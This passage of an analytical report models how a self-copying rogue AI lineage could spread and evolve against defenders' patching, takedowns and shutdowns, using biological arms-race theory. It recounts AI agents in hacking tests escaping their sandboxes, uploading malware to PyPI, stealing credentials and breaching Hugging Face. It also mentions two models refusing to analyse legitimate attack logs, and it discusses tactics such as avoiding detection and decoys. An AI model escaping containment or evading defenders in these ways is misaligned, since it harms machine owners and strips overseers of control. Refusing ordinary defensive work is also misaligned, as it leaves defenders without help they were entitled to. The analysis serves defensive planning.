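The first column of percentages below follows this curve. The other two show what would happen if defenders patched twice as fast, or if they halved the share that never gets a patch.

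| Time since listing | Present curve | Patching twice as fast | Half as many never patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 76% | 58% | 74% |
| 28 days | 35% | 16% | 32% |
| 90 days | 11% | 9% | 6% |
| 1 year | 9% | 9% | 4.5% |
| Median time to patch | 18 days | 9 days | 17 days |

Patching twice as fast halves the median time to patch but makes almost no difference after three months. Halving the share of machines that never get a patch hardly changes the median, but in the long run it halves the number of machines available to a lineage that depends on this flaw.

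Whether the 9% of machines still unpatched could sustain a lineage depends on how its copies choose targets. If they attack at random, patching cuts the number of new copies by 91%, so the population keeps growing only if each copy was producing more than 11 surviving copies before the patch. An agent that checks for the flaw first wastes little effort on patched machines, so the number of unpatched machines matters more than their share, and 9% of two million household devices is still 180,000.

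### Takedown

Takedown times have a long tail too. In *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* (2007), Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton found that the time it took to remove fake banking sites closely fitted a lognormal distribution, in which most sites disappear quickly but a few last far longer.

Suppose the servers running AI copies have lifetimes of this kind, with a median of 20 hours and a mean of 60. Half are gone within a day, but 7.5% are still running after a week. The longest-lived tenth account for 58% of the total running time. If every server starts new copies at a steady rate while it runs, that tenth also produces 58% of the new copies. Making the fastest takedowns even faster would therefore barely affect this population.

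Recent takedown times vary with what defenders have to remove. The US Justice Department seized Lumma's replacement sites within a day, while Kimwolf's new domains lasted about four days. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a faster case. During a hacking test that was supposed to have no internet access, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, the public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour.

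By then 15 systems had downloaded and run the program. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. If downloads had continued at the same rate for a day, 360 systems would have run the program. The rate might well have dropped, though, because automated scanners were among the first to install it.

### How long AI companies took to notice

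OpenAI has published a detailed chronology of the Hugging Face attack. The agents were taking hacking tests in a closed environment, where a server called Artifactory supplied them with software packages. They used the server to exchange messages and reach the internet.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory; around this time, an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access |
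| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports network scanning; staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the server offline, cancels credentials and blocks the known flaws |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents find a new way to exchange messages and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
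| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two incidents and blocks the test |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports the main model family shut down |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

OpenAI saw the first signs almost immediately but took 55 days to connect its agents to an attack on another company, mostly because it did not recognise what the warnings meant. It made the connection partly by luck, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

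The agents found a way round the July fixes in one to three days, depending on whether you count from the fixes or from when the tests resumed. OpenAI then took 12 days to stop them. If both sides continued at this pace, the formula for repeated updates implies that the defence would work only 8% to 20% of the time.

Cancelling credentials did not keep agents out permanently either. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a secret signing key that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage. They used it to create a new administrator credential. The storage had let one model inherit a key from another, although nobody had intended it to.

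Hugging Face responded faster. The agents went from one of its machines to administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the attack in the following days and used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. According to Tom's Hardware, it first had to find a suitable model, because two Anthropic models refused to read logs containing real attack commands.

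OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start checking its own tests on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April, at least 12 weeks before. Anthropic was initially able to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting transcripts for the evaluation group METR. The first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incident of similar severity. The January incident had gone unnoticed for at least six months, although the first three took a day to find once a search began.

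None of these agents formed a self-sustaining population, and the companies had records of what they did. OpenAI also controlled the computers that ran its models, yet one version kept running for ten days after the alert. Nobody would have comparable records of copies on stolen machines or be able to switch them all off.

### Generations per cycle

Detection takes a median of 14 days in Mandiant's data, and patching takes 18 days on the survival curve. Together they take 32 days, not counting the time needed to analyse the attack or write the patch. This total is rough because it adds medians from different samples. If a lineage stayed hidden as long as spies do, detection would take 122 days and the total would be 140.

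The table shows how many generations fit into these response times and shorter ones. The 54-minute figure doesn't include the time spent searching for a new server, so the numbers in that column are upper limits.

| Response time | 54 minutes per generation | 1.4 days per generation | A day or more per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 0.03 | 0.04 or fewer |
| 1 day | 27 | 0.7 | 1 or fewer |
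| 12 days (OpenAI in July) | 320 | 9 | 12 or fewer |
| 30 days | 800 | 22 | 30 or fewer |
| 140 days | 3,700 | 102 | 140 or fewer |

A one-day response would stop most copies in the two slower settings before they produced a second generation. If a lineage copied itself every 54 minutes, a one-day response would still leave time for selection, but only for large improvements. To grow from 1 copy in 10,000 to half the population within a day, a variant would have to leave 41% more copies per generation than its rivals. Over 30 days, about 1% more would be enough. A one-hour response would leave almost no time for selection.

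However, a fast response works only if it reaches nearly every copy. PyPI could act within an hour because one organisation controlled the only place that distributed the program. Patching millions of machines with different owners is much slower, and copies on machines that miss the patch can keep adapting for months.

A quick response also limits the number of copies. At the doubling time of 2.2 hours calculated earlier, one copy could become about 2,000 in a day if it never ran short of servers, but in an hour the number of copies would grow by only about 40%.

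### Emergency shutdown

If a lineage spread faster than defenders could patch, the defenders might try to cut off the networks or computers it uses. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are testing ways to stop agents and shut down the resources those agents use, but that no single switch exists because powerful AI systems run on many computers.

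In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) assessed three extreme measures that the United States could take alone and at short notice. He assumed that a rogue AI had spread worldwide, or soon would, and threatened catastrophe. He judged none of the measures reliable.

The first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions. Buildings would shield many computers, and the damage to power grids could hurt people more than the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

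Shutting down the internet is less destructive but very hard to do. Vermeer considers three ways:

- **Routing.** The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes that data should take. Most of them are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up other routes.
- **Domain names.** Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run the root servers that computers rely on to find websites by name. Stored copies of the records would keep most names working for about a day, and an agent could use numerical addresses instead.
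- **Physical connections.** More than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables carry traffic between networks. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but private and satellite links would remain.

A successful internet shutdown would slow copying between sites, but it would not remove any copies. People would have to find and delete them without the internet, which most machines use to receive patches. Copies inside a data centre could still spread over its internal network.

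The third measure is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some would find and delete it, while others, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy themselves and use up the computing power it needs. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, but they don't exist yet. Digital vermin would have to modify themselves to compete, which would make them a second evolving population that might escape control. A built-in off switch would reduce that risk, but the rogue AI could find and use it.

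Vermeer leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, though he suggests they would often be better than a nuclear pulse when defenders know where the AI is. A power cut would work best against copies on GPU servers, which are concentrated in relatively few buildings and can have the shortest generation times. It would do little against copies on household devices. It would also leave the AI's files on disk, so defenders would have to clean the servers before switching them back on.

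Any of these measures would also take time to approve, and Vermeer recommends that governments plan and coordinate before a crisis. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise in October 2025, participants had to advise the US president during a simulated global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to establish who was behind it. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in at Hugging Face to discover that the attackers were its own agents.

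## Can automated defence keep pace?

AI has helped defenders find security flaws and write patches much faster. It has done much less to speed up steps that depend on other people, such as checking reports, releasing new versions and installing them.

### Patches in 45 minutes

The US defence research agency DARPA tested automated patching in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of real software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, reports that the systems ran without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 in language-model credits.

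The finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). A patch took 45 minutes on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% of the flaws and patched 25%. The finalists' systems also found 18 real flaws and wrote 11 patches for them.

The $152 per task in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* is the cost per success of any kind, which could be just a demonstration that a flaw exists rather than a fix. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. A single system would probably cost less per fix, because the teams duplicated much of each other's work.

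The 45 minutes also does not include the steps after a patch is written. The teams did not have to persuade a maintainer to accept their patches or wait for millions of people to install them.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their own software. Anthropic also used its models to scan open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for these scans:

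| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic says a released patch may not be widely installed, but gives no count of installations. It sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside review, so some of those may be false alarms.

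The number of patches is disputed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed public list, 15 more than in September. But Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own total was 421 in early September. By Anthropic's count, maintainers then patched another 208 flaws in about eight weeks. The number of candidate flaws rose by 11,813 over the same period, or 57 for every patch. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the remaining 4,458 reported flaws.

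Many of those flaws may not need an urgent fix. Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Maintainers would also prioritise a flaw that AI copies were already using. The backlog is therefore a poor guide to how fast they would respond to an attack. It matters more because it contains real flaws that a rogue lineage could find for itself.

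Companies have fixed flaws in their own software much faster than open-source maintainers have fixed the flaws reported to them. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, and some had asked it to slow down. Companies using Claude on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox.

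Google patched 1,072 flaws in two releases of its Chrome browser, more than in the previous 23 combined (SecurityWeek). Its AI tools also check new code every day, and in May they stopped over 20 flaws from reaching users, according to Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*. Catching a flaw before release is better than patching it quickly, because no machine has to install a fix.

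Google also has agents that find and fix flaws in other people's software. In 2025 it announced that one of them, Big Sleep, had found a flaw in the database program SQLite that attackers were about to use. Another, CodeMender, writes patches, and it contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, according to SecurityBrief US. In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free testing service for open-source software, so that maintainers can receive a tested patch along with the bug report. Google's engineers still review every patch, according to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026).

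OpenAI's equivalent, Codex Security, produced 11,353 findings of high or critical severity in 30 days (The Hacker News, 2026). The figure doesn't include how many were fixed. Maintainers told OpenAI that they already had too many low-quality reports.

### Why a one-hour patch saves only a quarter

Suppose a countermeasure cycle takes 40 days: 12 for detection, 2 for analysis, 10 for writing the patch and 16 for deployment. If AI cuts patch writing from ten days to one hour, the cycle still takes 30 days. The general formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is

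new cycle = old cycle × (1 − f + f/k)

Here f is the share of the cycle that the stage takes up, and k is how many times faster the stage becomes. If f is 25%, even an instant patch could shorten the cycle by no more than a quarter.

| Change | Length of cycle | Generations at 54 minutes each | Generations at 1 day each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 days | 1,067 | 40 |
| Patch written in one hour | 30 days | 801 | 30 |
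| Deployment twice as fast | 32 days | 853 | 32 |
| Every stage twice as fast | 20 days | 533 | 20 |

Doubling the speed of every stage saves twice as much time as making patch writing 240 times as fast. AI can also speed up analysis, as it did for Hugging Face, but in this example analysis takes only two days. Detection and deployment take 28 of the 40 days, so most of the time that could be saved is in those two stages.

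### What helps defenders and what slows them

Defenders have far more computing power than a botnet the size of Kimwolf, which would match only about 40 H100 chips. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to its programme. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour to rent, that sum would pay for 40 of them for more than a century. This comparison somewhat overstates the defenders' advantage, because Anthropic values the credits at its own prices, and a lineage on stolen GPU servers could have much more computing power than Kimwolf.

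Access to source code is a smaller advantage. Attackers can read open-source code too, and keeping code secret gives limited protection, as Mythos Preview showed by building attacks from Windows patches.

Central updates help much more, because one company can send a fix to millions of machines at once, but it can also send a faulty one. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. Mistakes like this can stop hospitals and airlines from working, whereas a lineage that releases a faulty variant loses only a few copies. Defenders therefore have to test updates and install them in stages. They have to test AI-written patches just as carefully, since these can also introduce new flaws (The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026)).

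Network operators can legally cut off a customer whose devices send suspiciously large files, but false alarms limit how far they can automate this. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's 10 million customers have an infected device. A detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag 990 infected customers and about 10,000 uninfected ones. If a second, independent check kept 90% of the real cases and only 1% of the false ones, 891 infected customers and about 100 uninfected ones would remain. The second check makes automatic disconnection much more acceptable, but it takes time and misses more infected devices.

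When software and the devices that run it belong to different parties, fixes are delayed in ways that no single defender can prevent. Billions of devices use wolfSSL, a free library of encryption code. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The maintainers fixed the library, but each device remains vulnerable until its manufacturer adds the fixed version to its own software and the owner installs the update. Cheap devices whose makers release no updates never get the fix.

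Defenders are strongest in data centres, where a few companies control the hardware and can install updates or cut connections themselves. Data centres also hold most of the GPU servers that the fastest lineages would need. Copying is slower on household devices, where defenders are weakest.

### An attack with nobody defending

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of how well OpenAI's models attack a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Earlier test networks contained deliberate weaknesses, but the designers of this one reviewed its security and added no deliberate weaknesses (AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026)). GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical problem stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2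 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026)).

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models a head start, and no security team was watching the network.

The tests show that the models could find a way through a well-designed network, but not whether anyone would have caught them, because there were no active defenders. AISI has noted that its test networks also lack defensive tools and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms. A model in such a test has no incentive to avoid detection, and an attack that tried to avoid it might take much longer.

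How much this matters depends on how fast the defenders are. Suppose they are equally likely to notice an intruder in each hour of an attack. If the median time to detection is 14 days, as in Mandiant's cases, they have a 1% chance of noticing a 5.3-hour attack before it ends. With a median of one hour, the chance is 97%. Many companies today would therefore have done little better than the empty control room in the test, while one with fast automated detection might have stopped most of the runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

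A rogue lineage could not run GPT-6.2 Astra unless somebody stole its weights, so the result is more useful as a sign of what open-weight models may later be able to do.

### AI on both sides

Experiments with AI attackers and AI defenders in the same network are still rare. *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs*, published in October 2025 by Francesco Balassone, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, reports 23 contests between two teams. Each team had one agent to attack the other team's machine and another to patch its own.

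| Outcome | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Attacker got in | 28% |
| Defender patched a flaw | 54% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept the service running | 24% |
| Defender did both and kept every attacker out | 15% |

By the loosest measure, defenders did significantly better than attackers, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once defenders also had to keep the service running. More than half of the successful patches failed this condition, which any real company would insist on. The contests were small and used older models, and the defenders had only one machine to protect, so the percentages probably don't apply to company networks in 2026. But they show why the speed of patch writing is a poor measure of defence.

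A longer experiment could measure adaptation directly. Guan and colleagues plan to release the network where they tested their worm, and researchers could add AI defenders to it that change their methods as the worm does.

### Fixes that spread by themselves

If copies spread faster than owners install patches, defenders might want a fix that spreads in the same way. Somebody tried this in August 2003 by releasing a second worm, Welchia, a week after the Blaster worm began infecting Windows computers. Welchia entered through the same security hole, deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. But its search for more computers flooded networks with traffic, which disrupted Air Canada's check-in system and much of the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps.

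Welchia's author broke the law, since most countries prohibit accessing a computer without permission, even with good intentions. There are also strong safety reasons for the ban. Whoever releases a spreading fix can't test it on every machine it will reach, and restarting a medical device or factory controller at the wrong moment could injure someone. Owners who don't know about the fix can't prepare for it or tell it apart from an attack. A fix that could also rewrite itself might escape control, like Vermeer's "digital vermin".

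Courts have allowed more limited clean-ups. In April 2021 a court in Texas let the FBI delete backdoors from hundreds of email servers in the United States without asking their owners. The FBI did not patch the servers or look for other malware, and it acted more than five weeks after Microsoft disclosed the servers' flaws. In August 2023 the FBI took over the servers of Qakbot, a botnet of more than 700,000 computers, and used them to send infected machines a program that removed the malware.

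These operations avoided Welchia's worst problem because the clean-up did not spread from machine to machine, but they depended on access the attackers had left open. The FBI could not have used Qakbot's own command system if every infected computer had made its own decisions, as a self-copying agent would. Court orders also apply only within national borders, which would not contain an agent's copies.

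Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and patch flaws. Running it on a company's own network with the company's permission would remove the legal objection. But the worm took seven days to reach 62% of the hosts, and an owner with administrator access can usually patch every host in less time.

A fix that spreads by copying itself would also have to catch up with the rogue AI. Suppose a rogue lineage starts as one copy and doubles every 2.2 hours. A day later, defenders release one copy of a fix that doubles twice as fast. The fix would need another 24 hours to match the lineage in number, and by then there would be about 3.7 million copies of each, if enough machines existed. If defenders instead started the fix on 1,000 machines, it would catch up in about two hours, at roughly 3,700 copies. An ordinary central update could start on even more machines, because it can go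 to all of them at once.

The case for spreading fixes is therefore strongest for devices that have no such updates, but these are also the hardest to repair if something goes wrong. In 2017 a cruder program called BrickerBot wiped the memory of insecure household devices so that botnets could no longer use them, and many owners had to buy new ones.

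## Which side gains when both keep escalating?

Faster patching may bring defenders no lasting advantage if rogue AI adapts to each new defence. The biologist Leigh Van Valen described this kind of contest in 1973. The fossil record suggested to him that old groups of species were as likely to die out as young ones, so millions of years of adaptation had apparently not made them better at surviving. He proposed that their enemies and competitors had been adapting too. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

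Biologists dispute the fossil evidence, but the idea that opponents keep each other evolving has been very influential. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) describes several forms of this contest. In escalation, each side keeps improving the same ability. Bacteria resist more and more viruses, and the viruses infect more and more bacteria. In cycling, neither side improves overall. Viruses adapt to the most common bacteria, which lets rare bacteria do better and become common, and the viruses then adapt to those. An old type of bacterium can return once the viruses have lost the ability to infect it.

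Opponents can also keep changing tactics in response to each other without either becoming stronger. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013) found this in digital predators and prey. As the prey evolved to avoid predators, they tried a wider range of behaviour and became better at finding food, apparently by reusing parts of their escape behaviour. A skill that an AI lineage acquired to avoid detection might similarly help it find new machines.

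### Opponents from the past and the future

Escalation and cycling can look the same from month to month, because in both cases each side keeps changing in response to the other. Researchers tell the two apart by storing samples of hosts and parasites and later testing each against opponents from earlier and later times. If both sides are escalating, parasites from later than the host should do best, since they have had the most time to improve. If the contest is cycling, those later parasites may do worse than parasites from the host's own time, because they have adapted to different hosts.

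In 2002 Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey ran this test on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Phages from two transfers earlier (about 14 bacterial generations) infected the bacteria less well than phages from the same time, and phages from two transfers later infected them better. Gandon, Buckling and colleagues write in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space* that the results over longer intervals also fitted escalation. The longer intervals matter because cycling produces the same steady rise over short ones.

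*Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011) found that escalation between the same two species slowed over time, while selection for and against particular types continued. Some populations did produce phages that could infect every bacterium tested, or bacteria that resisted every phage, so a lack of useful mutations did not cause the slowdown (*What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?*). Escalation probably slowed because being able to infect or resist every opponent reduced fitness in other ways. *Salmonella* and one of its phages similarly escalated between transfers 2 and 10, then cycled between transfers 12 and 30 (*Phage-driven coevolution reveals trade-off between antibiotic and phage resistance in Salmonella anatum*).

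Resources affect whether the two sides escalate or cycle. In soil, which has few nutrients, *P. fluorescens* and its phage cycled from the start. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues found that adding nutrients moved the contest away from cycling (*Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*). By analogy, copies on GPU servers could run many evasive measures at once and keep escalating, while copies on TV boxes might have to drop one measure to add another. But an agent can save tactics it isn't using, so software may escalate for longer than microbes can.

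### Parasites revived from pond mud

Water fleas and one of their bacterial parasites both leave dormant stages in mud, where they can survive for decades. In *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues revived both from layers of mud in a Belgian pond. The layers were up to about 39 years old, and each covered two to four years. They exposed the water fleas from each layer to parasites from the same layer and from the layers just below and above it.

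| | Parasites from the past | From the same time | From the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected under escalation | Lowest success | Middle | Highest success |
| Expected under cycling, half a cycle apart | Low | High | Low |
| Water fleas infected in the experiment | 55% | 65% | 57% |

The parasites did best against water fleas from their own time, which fits cycling and rules out simple escalation. The differences were modest, though, and the pattern was clear in the first experiment, which used three parasite samples per layer, but not in the second, which used one.

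Gandon and colleagues worked out what this pattern implies. Suppose that the parasite population trails the host population by a share ℓ of a full cycle, and that the samples are a share d of a cycle apart. Parasites then do best against hosts from their own time only if

2ℓ < d < 1 − 2ℓ

This is possible only if ℓ is less than a quarter. So the parasites must have followed the water fleas closely, which suggests they could adapt faster than their hosts.

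Over the decades, the share of water fleas from their own time that the parasites could infect did not rise, but later parasites produced more spores in each water flea and reduced its fertility more. One side can therefore gain without winning more often. Defenders who counted only successful break-ins could miss an AI lineage that was evolving to make more copies of itself from each machine.

### Digital Red Queen

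*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), from MIT and the company Sakana AI, studied an arms race between programs written by a language model. It used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. Each warrior tries to crash the others and be the last one running. Warriors can copy themselves, overwrite their opponents' code or search the memory for enemies, but they can't run outside the simulation.

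The researchers first evolved warriors against fixed opponents. For each of 294 warriors written by people, they evolved a separate challenger in 1,000 steps. GPT-4.1 mini proposed changes to the code, and the simulation determined which versions survived. In the end, 89% of the human-written warriors lost to at least one challenger. A typical warrior that the model wrote without evolution beat only 1.7% of them. But the challengers were specialists, and on average each one beat or drew with only 28% of the human-written warriors.

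The researchers then changed the opponents from round to round. In each round, a new warrior evolved to beat the winners of earlier rounds, and its final version joined the opponents for the next. They ran the whole process 96 times, starting from a different human-written warrior each time. Over the rounds, the new warriors did better against human-written warriors they had never met, and one beat 80% of them.

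*Bacteria-phage coevolution and the emergence of generalist pathogens* found that phages able to infect many kinds of bacteria were more likely to arise when the bacteria were evolving too. If this applies to rogue AI, defenders who keep changing their methods could face more versatile opponents than defenders who rely on one method, although they would also stop more copies in the meantime.

The warriors from separate runs also became more alike in their results, but not in their code. This may be only limited help to defenders who watch what programs do instead of searching for known files, because Kumar and colleagues measured behaviour by a warrior's scores against 317 human opponents. Two warriors with similar scores may have used quite different tactics, so a monitor that detected one could still miss the other. The convergence was also weak. It appeared only in averages over many runs,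 and the fitted curves imply that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

The experiment covers only one side of an arms race, since earlier winners never changed again. Each new opponent also mattered less as the list grew, so the design itself caused some of the slowdown in later rounds. Researchers could add adaptive AI defenders to the network that Guan and colleagues built for their worm, save every version, and repeat the pond experiment with exact copies of both sides.

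### The rabbit and the fox

In their 1979 paper *Arms races between and within species*, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs suggested that the side of an arms race under stronger selection may evolve faster, giving it a built-in advantage. A rabbit that loses a race with a fox dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal. Slow rabbits should therefore leave far fewer descendants, but slow foxes only slightly fewer. Dawkins and Krebs called this the life-dinner principle.

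For 45 years, no one tested the argument in a formal model of both sides. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko did so in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* (2024) and found that the argument often fails, because the outcome of one chase doesn't determine how strong selection is over a lifetime. Their first model reduces to comparing the share of prey deaths caused by the predator with the share of predator deaths caused by failed hunting. Selection is stronger on the side with the larger share.

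Suppose foxes cause 20% of rabbit deaths, while hunger causes 40% of fox deaths. Selection on the foxes is then twice as strong, even though each chase matters more to the rabbit. If half the foxes disappeared and the others hunted as before, foxes would cause only 11% of rabbit deaths. This illustrates Dawkins's 1982 rare-enemy principle, that prey face little selection pressure to adapt to a predator they seldom meet.

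The difference in generation times also matters. Prey often have shorter generations than their predators, so they can respond to selection sooner. But in McLean and colleagues' second model, where both species' running speeds evolve, either species could end up ahead, and it wasn't always the one with shorter generations.

In that model, both species could also keep getting faster without changing the share of rabbits caught, because the gap between their speeds often settled at a constant size. Selection was strongest when the two were evenly matched. If foxes are two standard deviations faster on average, they win 92% of chases, and a small increase in either species' speed changes the outcome only 37% as much as it would if they were evenly matched.

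Rough-skinned newts carry a powerful nerve poison, tetrodotoxin. Garter snakes that eat them have evolved resistance to it, but a newt with enough poison can still kill a snake. Edmund Brodie III and Edmund Brodie Jr. argued in 1999 that arms races between predators and prey are most likely when the prey are dangerous in this way, because selection is strong on both sides only in such cases.

### Does the asymmetry apply to rogue AI?

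A rogue copy seems to be in the rabbit's position, since a defender who finds it will delete it. The evolution textbook Frozen Evolution applies the life-dinner principle to parasites, which are a closer parallel to rogue AI because they have to enter a host to survive. A parasite that can't overcome its host's defences dies, while an infected host usually loses only part of its fitness. Most owners of hijacked devices lose even less, and some never notice the intrusion.

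Selection for evading defenders still depends on how often defenders, rather than something else, put an end to copies. Copies can also stop because an owner unplugs the device or a rented server runs out of credit. McLean and colleagues' model gives the benefit to a copy that halves its risk of takedown:

| Share of losses that takedowns cause | Increase in the copy's average lifetime |
|---|---|
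| 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 82% |

If copies reproduce at a steady rate, those that avoid takedowns gain about the same percentage in descendants as takedowns remove from the rest. A lineage therefore gains little from hiding well while defenders pay little attention. Selection for hiding becomes strong only once takedowns are the main cause of loss, and by then takedowns may also be shrinking the population.

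The comparison fails more seriously for defenders, because they improve by deliberate choice rather than natural selection. A fox population gets faster when slow foxes leave fewer young. Even before they have lost anything, defenders can spend more money, hire specialists or copy a method that worked elsewhere, and they can increase their effort much more quickly than foxes can evolve to run faster.

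Whether they will do so depends on who bears the losses. If a hijacked TV box costs its owner $2 a month in electricity and slower internet, few owners would spend an evening fixing it. But two million such boxes would cost their owners $4 million a month, enough to justify a large joint effort by internet providers or a government. The asymmetry therefore holds for each owner but disappears if somebody acts for all of them. Police seized servers used by the Kimwolf botnet only after it had infected around two million devices.

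The delay can let the AI multiply many times over. If a population doubles every three days and defenders take 30 days to agree on a larger effort, 1,000 copies become about a million. Defenders may also cut back again once the number of copies falls. The rabbits in the model never came to escape almost every attack, because foxes that keep failing are under strong selection to improve. Defenders with small losses face no such automatic pressure, so they have to notice the problem and decide that it is worth solving.

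A lineage that did little damage might therefore attract less opposition. According to *Frozen Evolution*, parasites should become milder, down to some optimal level, because a dead host is useless to them. But the pond parasites became more harmful as they produced more spores. Copies face a similar trade-off, because using more of a machine's computing power would help them spread but make the owner more likely to notice.

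Attacks on hospitals, power grids or companies that could go bankrupt are more like the case of the newt and the snake. The victim may not survive a successful attack, so it has a strong reason to invest in defence. Defenders can also make their machines dangerous to attack by mixing in decoys that report any intruder. If 1% of machines are decoys and a copy attacks 100 at random, it has a 63% chance of hitting at least one. Decoys would make careless copying much riskier, but they would also favour copies that can recognise them.

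The life-dinner principle is therefore weak evidence that rogue AI would win an arms race. It is a good reason to expect people to respond slowly to a small, scattered population whose victims hardly notice it. It applies much less to a large population, because by then the defenders' losses may be large enough for them to act together.

### What are old defences worth?

If both sides only escalated, an old defence would eventually become useless, because every remaining opponent could overcome it. But if tactics cycle, dropping the defence makes the old tactic more likely to return.

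Immune systems sometimes drop defences in this way. Gandon and colleagues describe a patient with chronic hepatitis C whose blood in 1990 contained no antibodies that could block the virus the patient then carried. A year later, the patient's blood could block the 1990 virus but could no longer block the one from 1977.

Their model of cycling can be used to calculate how much such a delay matters. Suppose that copies gradually alternate between two tactics, so that at each extreme all of them use the same one. Defenders have a separate defence against each tactic and shift their effort from one to the other, but with a lag. The share of copies that meet the right defence is then, on average,

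share stopped = 0.5 + 0.25 × cos(2πℓ)

where ℓ is the defenders' lag as a share of a full cycle.

| Defenders' lag | Share of copies that meet the right defence |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
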